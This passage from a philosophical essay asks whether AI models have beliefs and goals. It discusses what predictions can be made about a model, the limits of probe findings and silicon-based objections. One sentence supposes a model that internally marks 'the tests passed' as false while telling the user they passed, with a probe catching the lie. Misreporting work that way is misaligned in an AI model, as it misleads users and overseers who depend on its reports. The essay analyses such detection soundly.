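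An engineer can make some useful predictions without any findings about people. If she knows that an edited model represents the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome and that its goal is to help a tourist see it, she can predict that it will recommend a flight to Rome. Chalmers thinks that part of having beliefs and goals is plausibly acting on those goals in light of those beliefs, so this principle should apply to AI systems even if much of human psychology does not. Every option except the behavior-only view allows such a prediction. The engineer could also detect some lies this way. If a reliable probe showed that a model marked "the tests passed" as false while it wrote to the user that they had passed, she would have reason to be suspicious, whether or not the model's state belonged in the same category as human beliefs.

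### Two mistaken inferences

Calling a network state a "belief" does not show that it is like a human belief. A researcher may say that a probe has found a model's belief about Paris when she means only that the model's activations separate true sentences from false ones. The probe did not test whether the model will still hold the belief next week, defend it against a misleading user, or recall it when the question is reversed. The same caution applies to "understanding", since a model may have a feature that activates for many descriptions of a bridge but be unable to explain why the bridge stays up.

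Running on silicon also does not show that a model has no beliefs. It would settle the question only if believing depended on something silicon cannot provide, and a critic would have to say what that is. Rosa Cao tries to do this for the brain as a whole by appealing to the chemistry of neurons, but her argument does not show that storing and using the fact that Paris is in France depends on nitric oxide. Unstable answers are better evidence against belief because they bear on what beliefs do. They would count equally against a person who gave a different answer each time someone rephrased the question.
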